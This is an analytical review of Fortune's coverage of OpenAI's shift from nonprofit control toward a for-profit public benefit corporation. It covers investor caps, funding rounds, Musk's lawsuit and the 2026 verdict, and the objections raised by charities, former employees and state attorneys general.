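# Fortune's coverage of OpenAI's move from nonprofit control toward a for-profit company

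## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan Fortune reported in 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The for-profit arm released products later, once it had to show that it could earn revenue. The nonprofit kept control of the business because it could appoint and remove the directors, and so decide what the business did. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders prepared to end that control. They gave up the plan in May 2025, and in October 2025 they completed a compromise that gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit formally in charge.

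Fortune, the American business magazine, followed these events in staff reports, newsletters and stories bought from news agencies. Kali Hays wrote the two most important staff reports for 2024. Jessica Mathews covered the fundraising, while David Meyer, Sharon Goldman and Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the upheaval among OpenAI's executives. In *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, the magazine's tech editor, Oreskovic (2025), called the retreat of 5 May 2025 more than an about-face. Goldman also wrote for Eye on AI, a newsletter that Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, co-authors. Nolan (2025) explained the finished deal in its 28 October 2025 edition. Most of the agency stories were by Thalia Beaty of the Associated Press (AP) and Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg.

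Hays based her first Fortune report on what people told her. Several later pieces by Fortune staff took the terms of the plan from Reuters, Bloomberg or CNBC rather than from Fortune's own sources.

### The structure before 2025

Investors could not buy shares in OpenAI's nonprofit because it had none. Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* that the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled a second for-profit entity. Microsoft and other outside investors were instead putting their billions into that second entity.

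*How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025), published on the site TechRepublic, describes OpenAI's own chart of its structure. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which exercised control. The holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and it owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the business at the bottom. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. Hays therefore had the order right but simplified one point, since some investors held their interest through the holding company, a step above Microsoft.

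When it announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's charter first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, later quoted the business's operating agreement, under which the mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit."

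OpenAI also capped how much an investor could earn. For the first round, it set the cap at 100 times the investment, a figure Fortune (2019) reported in July of that year. For example, an investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. If the investor's share of the profits came to $40 million, the investor kept all of it. If it came to $250 million, the investor kept $100 million and the nonprofit got the other $150 million.

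The hundredfold limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and later ones were lower, as it had expected. In Fortune on 11 January 2023, Mathews and Kahn described documents they had seen for Microsoft's coming investment. Microsoft would have put in a total of $13 billion and could make as much as $92 billion, about seven times its money. Under the documents' terms, a group of "first close partners" would recover their principal first, and then 75% of OpenAI's profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its own. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change when the post appeared. If the reports were right, the limit would have doubled in about four years, and the nonprofit's claim on profits above it would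 have shrunk accordingly.

OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) reports that the board had lost trust in his candor. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but could not overrule the decision. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023), written on 21 November before the outcome was clear, predicted that the nonprofit side would lose. Aspan drew on the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's argument that the board had all the governance rights but the investors had the money. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's employees, which threatened to leave the board in control of an empty company. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, so Aspan's prediction held, at least for that week. Investors still had less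 reason for comfort than her headline implied, because it had taken the prospect of a mass exit to reverse a decision that the board had full legal power to make.

### The plan, September to December 2024

On 13 September 2024 Hays reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI's structure would change. He was speaking at a weekly company-wide meeting where employees could question him live. According to two people familiar with the exchange, he admitted that OpenAI had effectively outgrown its structure. He said it would move away from nonprofit control sometime in the following year, but gave no details of what would come next. Earlier reports, going back months, had said only that he was considering such a step.

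Two unnamed sources are fairly weak support for the report, but OpenAI did not dispute it. Its spokesperson replied that the nonprofit "is core to our mission and will continue to exist," which addressed the nonprofit's existence but not its control, the subject of the story. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly moving away from its complicated non-profit structure next year* credited Fortune but left out a link in the corporate chain, saying that Microsoft's money went into the holding company.

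Reuters reported the terms two weeks later, on 25 September. The nonprofit would survive only as a minority shareholder, investors' returns would no longer have a cap, and Altman would hold equity in OpenAI for the first time. Meyer and Goldman relayed the report in Fortune the next day, in an article on the resignation of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On 27 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, described a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was considering a 7% stake for Altman, worth around $10 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. The article also cited CNBC, which reported, based on an anonymous employee's account, that Altman had told staff there were no plans for a "giant equity stake" and "no current plans here." The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said that the board had discussed whether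 to pay Altman in equity but had discussed no specific figures and made no decision. The denial was therefore narrower than the headline suggests, because it ruled out a settled plan for a very large stake but not the possibility of equity. Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also told staff that investors were concerned about his having no stake. Investors commonly want a chief executive to gain and lose along with them. However, Altman sat on the board, and under the 2019 rules a director with a stake could not vote on conflicts between investors and the mission.

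OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. As Hays (2024) noted in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, this was the first public confirmation of what she had reported in September. The title is imprecise, because the business had been for-profit since 2019 and the plan would change who controlled it. OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

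| | Structure before 2025 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit | The PBC itself |
| Investors' returns | Capped at a multiple negotiated with each investor | Ordinary shares, with no cap |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | All profit above the caps | Shares in the PBC, number not stated |
| Duty of the business | Mission ahead of profit | A balance between shareholders, other affected people and the mission |

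Fortune also ran Bloomberg's story that day, which slightly misreported the nonprofit's stake. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*, wrote that the nonprofit would hold a "significant interest" in the new company. OpenAI had used those words for the interest the nonprofit already had, which "would take the form of shares in the PBC at a fair valuation." OpenAI made no promise about the size of the new stake.

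Hays's December piece also said, incorrectly, that if OpenAI achieved AGI, investors would get none of the financial benefits because of how OpenAI would license such tools. Crouse describes a narrower provision, under which Microsoft's existing licenses to OpenAI's technology would end, along with other commercial terms, once the board declared that AGI had arrived. In 2019 OpenAI had told investors that they could earn a capped return if it succeeded in its mission, which it meant to do mainly by building AGI.

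### What a public benefit corporation is

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors may weigh other groups' interests only so far as doing so helps the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. Anthropic, a rival AI company, also incorporated as a PBC (Fortune, 2025).

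The duty is real but hard to enforce. A director meets it by making any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The people the benefit is meant to reach cannot sue. The company must report its progress to stockholders every two years but need not publish the report.

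The plan would have changed OpenAI's mission from its first priority to one of three. OpenAI presented this as an improvement, complaining in December 2024 that its existing structure kept directors from taking investors' interests directly into account. Critics of the plan valued the existing structure for that restriction.

Two Fortune pieces gave the new form the wrong name. Meyer and Goldman, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI would become a "B Corporation." On 17 April 2025, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, called it a "for-profit public benefit corporation (a B Corp.)." A B Corp is a business certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains that a company must score at least 80 points on B Lab's assessment of its social and environmental impact to be certified, and must recertify every three years.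 A company becomes a PBC by amending its incorporation papers, with no performance standard to meet. The two overlap because a corporation in a state that offers the legal status must adopt it before B Lab will certify it, which probably explains the mistake. Still, a reader who knew the B Corp label could have thought that an outside body would check OpenAI's conduct, which the plan did not provide for.

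### The investors' case

OpenAI justified the change by the amount of money it needed. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. By December 2024 it was pointing to the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing in AI, and saying that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

Even so, investors paid a high price in the round OpenAI had just closed. On 2 October 2024, Mathews (2024) reported in *IT'S OFFICIAL* that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, roughly double its February valuation. The venture firm Thrive Capital led the round, and the other backers included Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Mathews calculated that the valuation was about 13 times the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, compared with 5.3 times for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and roughly 16 times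 for Nvidia.

At this price, the size of the cap matters. The original hundredfold limit would hardly have affected a new investor, because OpenAI would have had to be worth $15.7 trillion, a hundred times its $157 billion valuation, to reach it. A sevenfold limit like Microsoft's would start to limit returns at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, which several listed technology companies had already passed. Mathews gave no cap for the new investors, so these figures are only a rough guide to what they stood to lose. But Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that they could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed its change of structure within two years.

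The next funding round was tied more closely to the restructuring. *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (Ghaffary, 2025), a Bloomberg article that Fortune ran on 1 April 2025, described a $40 billion round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. OpenAI would get $10 billion at first and $30 billion by the end of the year. If it had not finished restructuring by then, SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion. Ghaffary's source also said that the restructuring would make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. Two weeks later, Goldman wrote in Eye on AI that the full $40 billion depended on the restructuring, and that OpenAI had argued that it needed to remove the nonprofit's control to raise funds.

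SoftBank's published terms are narrower than that. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, and $10 billion if it did not. An economic waterfall is the order in which a business pays out its profits, so the condition was about replacing the capped profit rights. The announcement did not make the end of nonprofit control a condition. It is only a summary of the contract, but later events support it. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI swapped the capped rights for ordinary stock and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, left the nonprofit in control. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that it paid the rest of its share on 26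 December and that the round totalled $41 billion. The cap was therefore the obstacle for SoftBank, the largest investor. Investors may well have preferred a business free of the nonprofit, but SoftBank paid in full while the nonprofit kept control.

### What the nonprofit would have to receive

US tax law requires money and assets donated to a tax-exempt organization to stay within the charitable sector, as Beaty (2024) explained in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, an AP explainer that Fortune republished on 12 October 2024. If the organization becomes a for-profit company, that company generally has to pay another charity the fair market value of the assets. Without this rule, donors would in effect be funding a startup whose gains went to someone else. OpenAI's nonprofit was going to continue, so this would not have been a plain conversion, but some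 of the experts Beaty cited argued that the nonprofit would still have to receive fair market value for whatever passed to the business.

Beaty listed intellectual property, patents, commercial products and licenses as assets the nonprofit might have owned. Her last question, what it was worth to give up control of the for-profit subsidiaries, was harder. Appraisers can value a patent from its expected income or from similar sales, but nobody had sold anything much like control of OpenAI, and most of the value of that control was not income. It was the power to hold back a product, dismiss a chief executive or put the charter ahead of a payout. An appraiser could estimate the value of that power from what investors would pay to remove it, or from what the nonprofit would have to spend to protect its mission equally well by other means. There is no reason to expect the two sums to be close,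 and the second may be impossible to determine.

Taylor told the AP that in any restructuring the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit." The December plan used similar terms, and independent financial advisers would set a fair value for the nonprofit's interest. Neither Taylor nor the plan mentioned a separate payment for control. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer at the firm Venable, told Beaty that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision and will often defer to the board if no director stands to gain financially. Altman's possible equity was therefore a legal matter as well as a question of pay. By the end of December, OpenAI was in talks with regulators in California and Delaware, according to Bloomberg, and Musk had asked a federal court to block the conversion.

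## Musk's lawsuit against the conversion

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June. On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court. By November his complaint had grown to 26 claims and he had two co-plaintiffs. One was xAI, the rival AI company he had started in 2023. The other was Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of his businesses and is the mother of four of his children. The defendants included OpenAI, Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft.

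Musk mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had obtained his donations by promising a charity that would put people ahead of profit, and had then built a business for private gain. OpenAI answered that he was a competitor trying to slow it down. "This has always been about competition," the company said in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), an AP story that Fortune ran on 5 March 2025. It added that Musk's emails showed he had wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. OpenAI filed counterclaims against him on 9 April (OpenAI, 2025).

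Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome. That gave the court reason to treat his testimony with care, but it could not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to use the donations for charitable purposes.

### The request for an injunction

Late in 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen the conversion until the trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that he will probably win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors him, and that the order serves the public interest. Federal courts in California also allow a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still succeed if the balance of hardship tips sharply in his favor and he meets the other two conditions.

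Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments in Oakland on 4 February 2025. Fortune again ran an AP story, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers said it was a "stretch" for Musk to claim irreparable harm, called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires," and asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk and Altman had been very close at the time. "That is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake," she said. But she also found it plausible that Musk was telling the truth and said she would let a jury decide.

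The judge refused the injunction on 4 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) covers four requests, and she denied each for a different reason.

| What Musk's side wanted to stop | Why the judge refused | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that investors would not fund OpenAI's rivals | No admissible evidence of a boycott, and xAI had raised over $11 billion | She dismissed Musk's own claim; xAI's survived |
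| People from Microsoft sitting on OpenAI's board | Both had left before Musk made the claim | Dismissed |
| The conversion, or any transfer of the nonprofit's important assets | Unclear whether a charitable trust existed | She offered an early trial |
| Deals in which a defendant had a financial interest | Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI, so they had no right to sue | Dismissed |

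### Whether the donations created a trust

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for the purpose the donor intended when giving them. If Musk's gifts had created one, OpenAI's directors could not have changed that purpose on their own. California courts prefer to treat a restricted gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the donor can take back if the recipient breaks the condition. But Musk still had to show that his gifts were restricted, and there was no contract or gift document to show it.

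Musk relied on emails to support his case. In June 2015 Altman described his plans to Musk, including a nonprofit "for the good of the world," and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Judge Gonzalez Rogers found these exchanges "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its founders had solicited Musk's money on the promise of staying a nonprofit. But she also weighed evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She called his chance of success a toss-up, which was not enough for an injunction.

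The other three conditions depended on whether there was a trust. If there was, she reasoned, preventing a breach of it would serve the public, and the balance of hardship would "certainly tip" toward Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using "the public's money" to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. She meant donations that taxpayers had subsidized through tax deductions, so this does not contradict her remark in February, which was about harm to Musk personally. The sliding scale lets strong showings on hardship and harm make up for doubt about the merits. It did not help Musk, probably because his showings on both were strong only if he was right about the merits.

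Gonzalez Rogers was willing to hold an early trial because the conversion would harm the public if Musk was right, and it might be finished before an ordinary trial could begin. She did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, so she offered to try the trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025 and to put everything else on hold.

Reports differ on how much Musk gave. Gonzalez Rogers put his donations at more than $44 million and called the figure undisputed. Fortune has also printed $100 million. The AP stories gave about $45 million, a figure from Musk's lawyer. By the time of the trial, the usual figure was about $38 million, which appears in Roytburg (2026), the Fortune staff report *Musk vs. Altman*, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The AP stories also called Musk an early "investor," but he had donated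 his money rather than bought a stake, so he needed a trust or a contract to have any say in what OpenAI did with it.

### Fortune's two accounts of the ruling

O'Brien and Ortutay reported the refusal and the offer of a trial accurately and quoted both sides, but they did not explain what a charitable trust was or why it mattered so much to the case. Two days later, Fortune published its own analysis. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) argued that the whole case depended on whether Musk's donations had created a trust. The judge had strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the plan if they had, but without a trust Musk had no standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

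This is a good reading of the ruling, though the first half goes a little too far. Musk would have had to prove a breach as well as a trust, and Gonzalez Rogers had not decided whether the plan would be a breach. OpenAI could still have argued that a nonprofit that continued its work and received fair value for its assets was keeping to its purpose. Meyer's argument on standing would have been stronger if he had mentioned that the judge had already rejected OpenAI's challenge for the time being, treating Musk as a settlor, the person who creates a trust.

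Meyer also quoted Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, who compared Musk to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. "Without a binding legal contract," she said, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. The court was considering the broader question of whether the donations had created a contract or a trust, and a donor without a contract might still have created a trust.

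Meyer got some of the procedural details wrong. He wrote that the suit contained four claims and that the judge had dismissed three of them completely. It contained 26 claims and four requests for an injunction, and xAI's boycott claim was still pending. He also described the fall trial as definite, when the judge had offered it and told the two sides to confer.

Meyer's other main source, Michael Dorff of UCLA, had told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the ruling was "a big win" for Musk. A pending trial would be an obstacle because directors who went ahead with a conversion that a court later found illegal could be personally liable. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took a similar view in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), saying that the judge thought there "might well be" a trust and a serious flaw in the plan but wanted more evidence. OpenAI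 still completed its recapitalization in October 2025, six months before the trial, though by then it had given up trying to end the nonprofit's control.

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group of buyers to acquire all the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. O'Brien and Ortutay called it a bid for "a controlling stake in the nonprofit," though a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Musk later said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI dropped the conversion, and OpenAI formally rejected the offer the next day.

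OpenAI told the court that Musk could hardly argue against any transfer of its assets when he had offered to buy them himself. Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant." Gonzalez Rogers wrote in a footnote that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm, but that she did not need to consider it because he had already failed to meet his burden.

The bid mattered more for the fair market value that the nonprofit was due. Musk's group had now named a figure for the nonprofit's financial claim and its control of the business together. Meyer pointed out that if the nonprofit received less than $97.4 billion in cash or shares, the state attorneys general could use the bid to argue that the plan was against the public interest. (His sentence has "for-profit" where he must have meant the nonprofit.)

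The bid was weaker evidence than a completed sale would have been. The bidder was a competitor with his own reasons for wanting control, and he had said he would withdraw if OpenAI gave up its plan. The board could also have refused to sell at any price, but it would then have had trouble explaining why it had accepted much less from its own investors. In the end it did not have to. The University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* puts Microsoft's share after the recapitalization at 27% and that of other investors and employees at 47%, which leaves 26% for the nonprofit. At OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion at the time, that stake was worth around $130 billion on paper, and the nonprofit also kept formal control.

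### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used the lawsuit to demand documents from groups that had criticized its restructuring. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune staff report of 10 October 2025, covers the subpoena of Encode, a nonprofit that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, then a California bill and now a law, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

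Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said he had received a similar demand for every document relating to OpenAI's governance and investors. He wrote that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man I wish." In practice, he said, the demand meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

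Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind all of them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Calvin told Goldman that Musk did not fund Encode. The group had refused to hand over any documents for that reason, and OpenAI had not responded.

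Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company. He acknowledged that he might be risking his career and wrote that "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was "out to get us," but said OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding and its contacts with Musk, since OpenAI's defense was that a competitor was behind the suit. It does much less to explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. The demands went well beyond the purpose Kwon gave for them, though Goldman's story does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

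### The trial of 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the main claims without a trial, arguing that there was no charitable trust and that Musk would have no standing to enforce one. She refused on 15 January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026), the claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust could all go ahead. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial opened.

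Roytburg's report on the opening day is Fortune's fullest account of what was at stake. Musk wanted the court to undo the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. His best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk in a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie."

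Roytburg's legal expert, Sam Brunson of Loyola University Chicago, thought Musk would probably lose anyway. He said donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course unless they can prove it defrauded them. Roytburg did not mention that Musk had just dropped his fraud claims, which meant this exception no longer applied to his case. She also dated the for-profit subsidiary to 2023 instead of 2019, and wrote that the nonprofit "retains all the upside" from it. That was never true, because investors were entitled to capped returns.

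On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree, but she adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, made clear that the jurors had not ruled on the merits. She took most of the courtroom news from CNBC, Reuters and Wired, and added a statement from Microsoft and an analysis from the first week by her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had written that most legal analysts expected Musk to lose.

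Goldman gave the time limit as three years, which slightly simplifies it. The American Bazaar lists a separate cutoff for each claim. OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of had happened before 5 August 2021 for the first claim (three years before he filed the federal suit), 5 August 2022 for the second (two years before he filed it) and 14 November 2021 for the third (three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant).

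Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that the jury had not reached his main accusation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) shows a verdict form on which the jurors answered only questions about timing. But the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot." Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

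The verdict went against Musk, which answered the question in Meyer's headline, at least in the trial court. The rest of Meyer's analysis was not tested. He had expected the trial to decide whether a few friendly emails and $45 million could bind OpenAI to remain a charity, but the jury did not have to resolve that question.

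## Objections from former employees, charities and state attorneys general

Musk's right to sue depended on his donations, but Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, could act against OpenAI's nonprofit on the public's behalf. Three groups of critics, who did not all want the same thing, went on record in April 2025. A coalition of California charities and labor groups petitioned Bonta, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's case, and a group of scholars, advocates and former employees wrote to both attorneys general.

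### What the attorneys general could do

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so a state's attorney general can sue them on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general had this authority over OpenAI because its founders incorporated the nonprofit there. OpenAI's critics relied on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which Delaware's Supreme Court held the state's attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries.

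California had authority because the nonprofit had its headquarters and had built up its assets there. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the state's powers, which extend to charities from elsewhere that do business or hold property in California. Bonta could investigate whether OpenAI was keeping to its stated purpose, make people testify under oath and produce records, and go to court. The petitioners accepted that Delaware law governed internal matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California had the closer connection to the assets. OpenAI's lawyers did not contest this in their May reply, writing that questions of authority were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices.

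Fortune reported that the restructuring required approval from both attorneys general. The critics cited powers to investigate and sue, which differ from a power to approve, but the difference mattered little in practice. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had to notify California of a major transaction and that the attorneys general had no deadline for deciding. OpenAI did have a deadline under SoftBank's funding terms, so a slow review could hurt it almost as much as a lawsuit.

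Both offices had become involved before the spring. Bonta's had asked OpenAI for answers by 8 January, and told The Markup (2025) that it could not comment on "an ongoing investigation." Jennings had filed her own brief in Musk's case on 30 December 2024. In April, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue in California's name, noting his financial interest through xAI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

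### The coalition that wanted full payment

The petition reached Bonta on 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that the coalition has about 60 members and is led by the San Francisco Foundation and the advocacy group LatinoProsperity. Their model was California's approach in the 1990s, when the state required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund new, independent foundations.

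The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring until he had a full account of the nonprofit's assets. They said any valuation had to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and come to at least the $97.4 billion that Musk's group had bid. They wanted all the assets to then go to charities with no ties to OpenAI. Goldman, who covered the petition in two Fortune pieces, described its focus as fair market value. That description fits the valuation demands but leaves out the last demand, which would have taken the assets away from OpenAI's nonprofit altogether. The coalition had lost faith in the board after Altman's return in November 2023.

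In its press release, San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition cited up to $300 billion in charitable assets, but that was the value of the whole business, including what investors owned. The petitioners also argued that OpenAI was breaking federal tax law by enriching investors. They said that under Microsoft's terms, the nonprofit would at one stage receive only 2% of profits until Microsoft reached its $92 billion cap. But six days later Bonta's office told Musk that the Internal Revenue Service handles questions of tax status.

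OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the nonprofit's assets consisted mainly of its stake in the business, which nobody had diverted. They said the nonprofit had transferred other assets to the for-profit arm in 2019 at fair value, based on an independent valuation. The petitioners had said that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general, and the lawyers replied that it had. The filing they cited is dated November 2020, some 20 months after OpenAI announced the change. The lawyers also objected that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring "that is not being contemplated." OpenAI had dropped that plan by then, but was still pursuing it when the petitioners wrote.

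### The advisory commission

Meanwhile, OpenAI was courting the same charities. On 2 April it announced a commission to advise on its nonprofit's future work. On 15 April it named the members, including Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, a large health foundation. The endowment's current head had signed the petition the week before.

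Goldman suggested in Eye on AI on 17 April that the commission "may be only partly about philanthropy." She argued that OpenAI needed Bonta on its side, and that well-known advisers could help show it still cared about its nonprofit mission. She also thought the commission marked the end of an era, since a nonprofit set up to make AGI safe would now be helping other charities use AI, perhaps by buying OpenAI's products.

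OpenAI's chief global officer, Chris Lehane, said the nonprofit would invest in communities as the business grew in value, put AI tools in the hands of charities, and free donors' money from overhead and staffing. The commission's advisers had 90 days to report, and the board would use their advice to shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025."

Goldman based her reading on timing. She stressed that the commission came a week after the petition, but OpenAI had announced it a week before the petition. The coalition had been pressing Bonta since January, though, so OpenAI could still have been responding to its campaign. The best support for Goldman's reading came later from OpenAI's lawyers, who told Bonta that the company had created the commission and increased its contact with nonprofits to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors." They added that the commission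 had contacted every petitioner for ideas. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, called the commission "a calculated PR stunt." None of this means that the charitable plans were insincere, but they did not address who would control the business.

### What the former employees said they had been promised

On 11 April, Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. An amicus brief lets outsiders offer a judge their view of a case. The twelve included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo and William Saunders, and most had worked on AI safety or policy.

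Goldman devoted most of her story to an attached declaration by one of the former employees, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticize the company. He concluded that OpenAI's charter was a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people. Working for a competitor gave him a possible motive to criticize OpenAI, but he also told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

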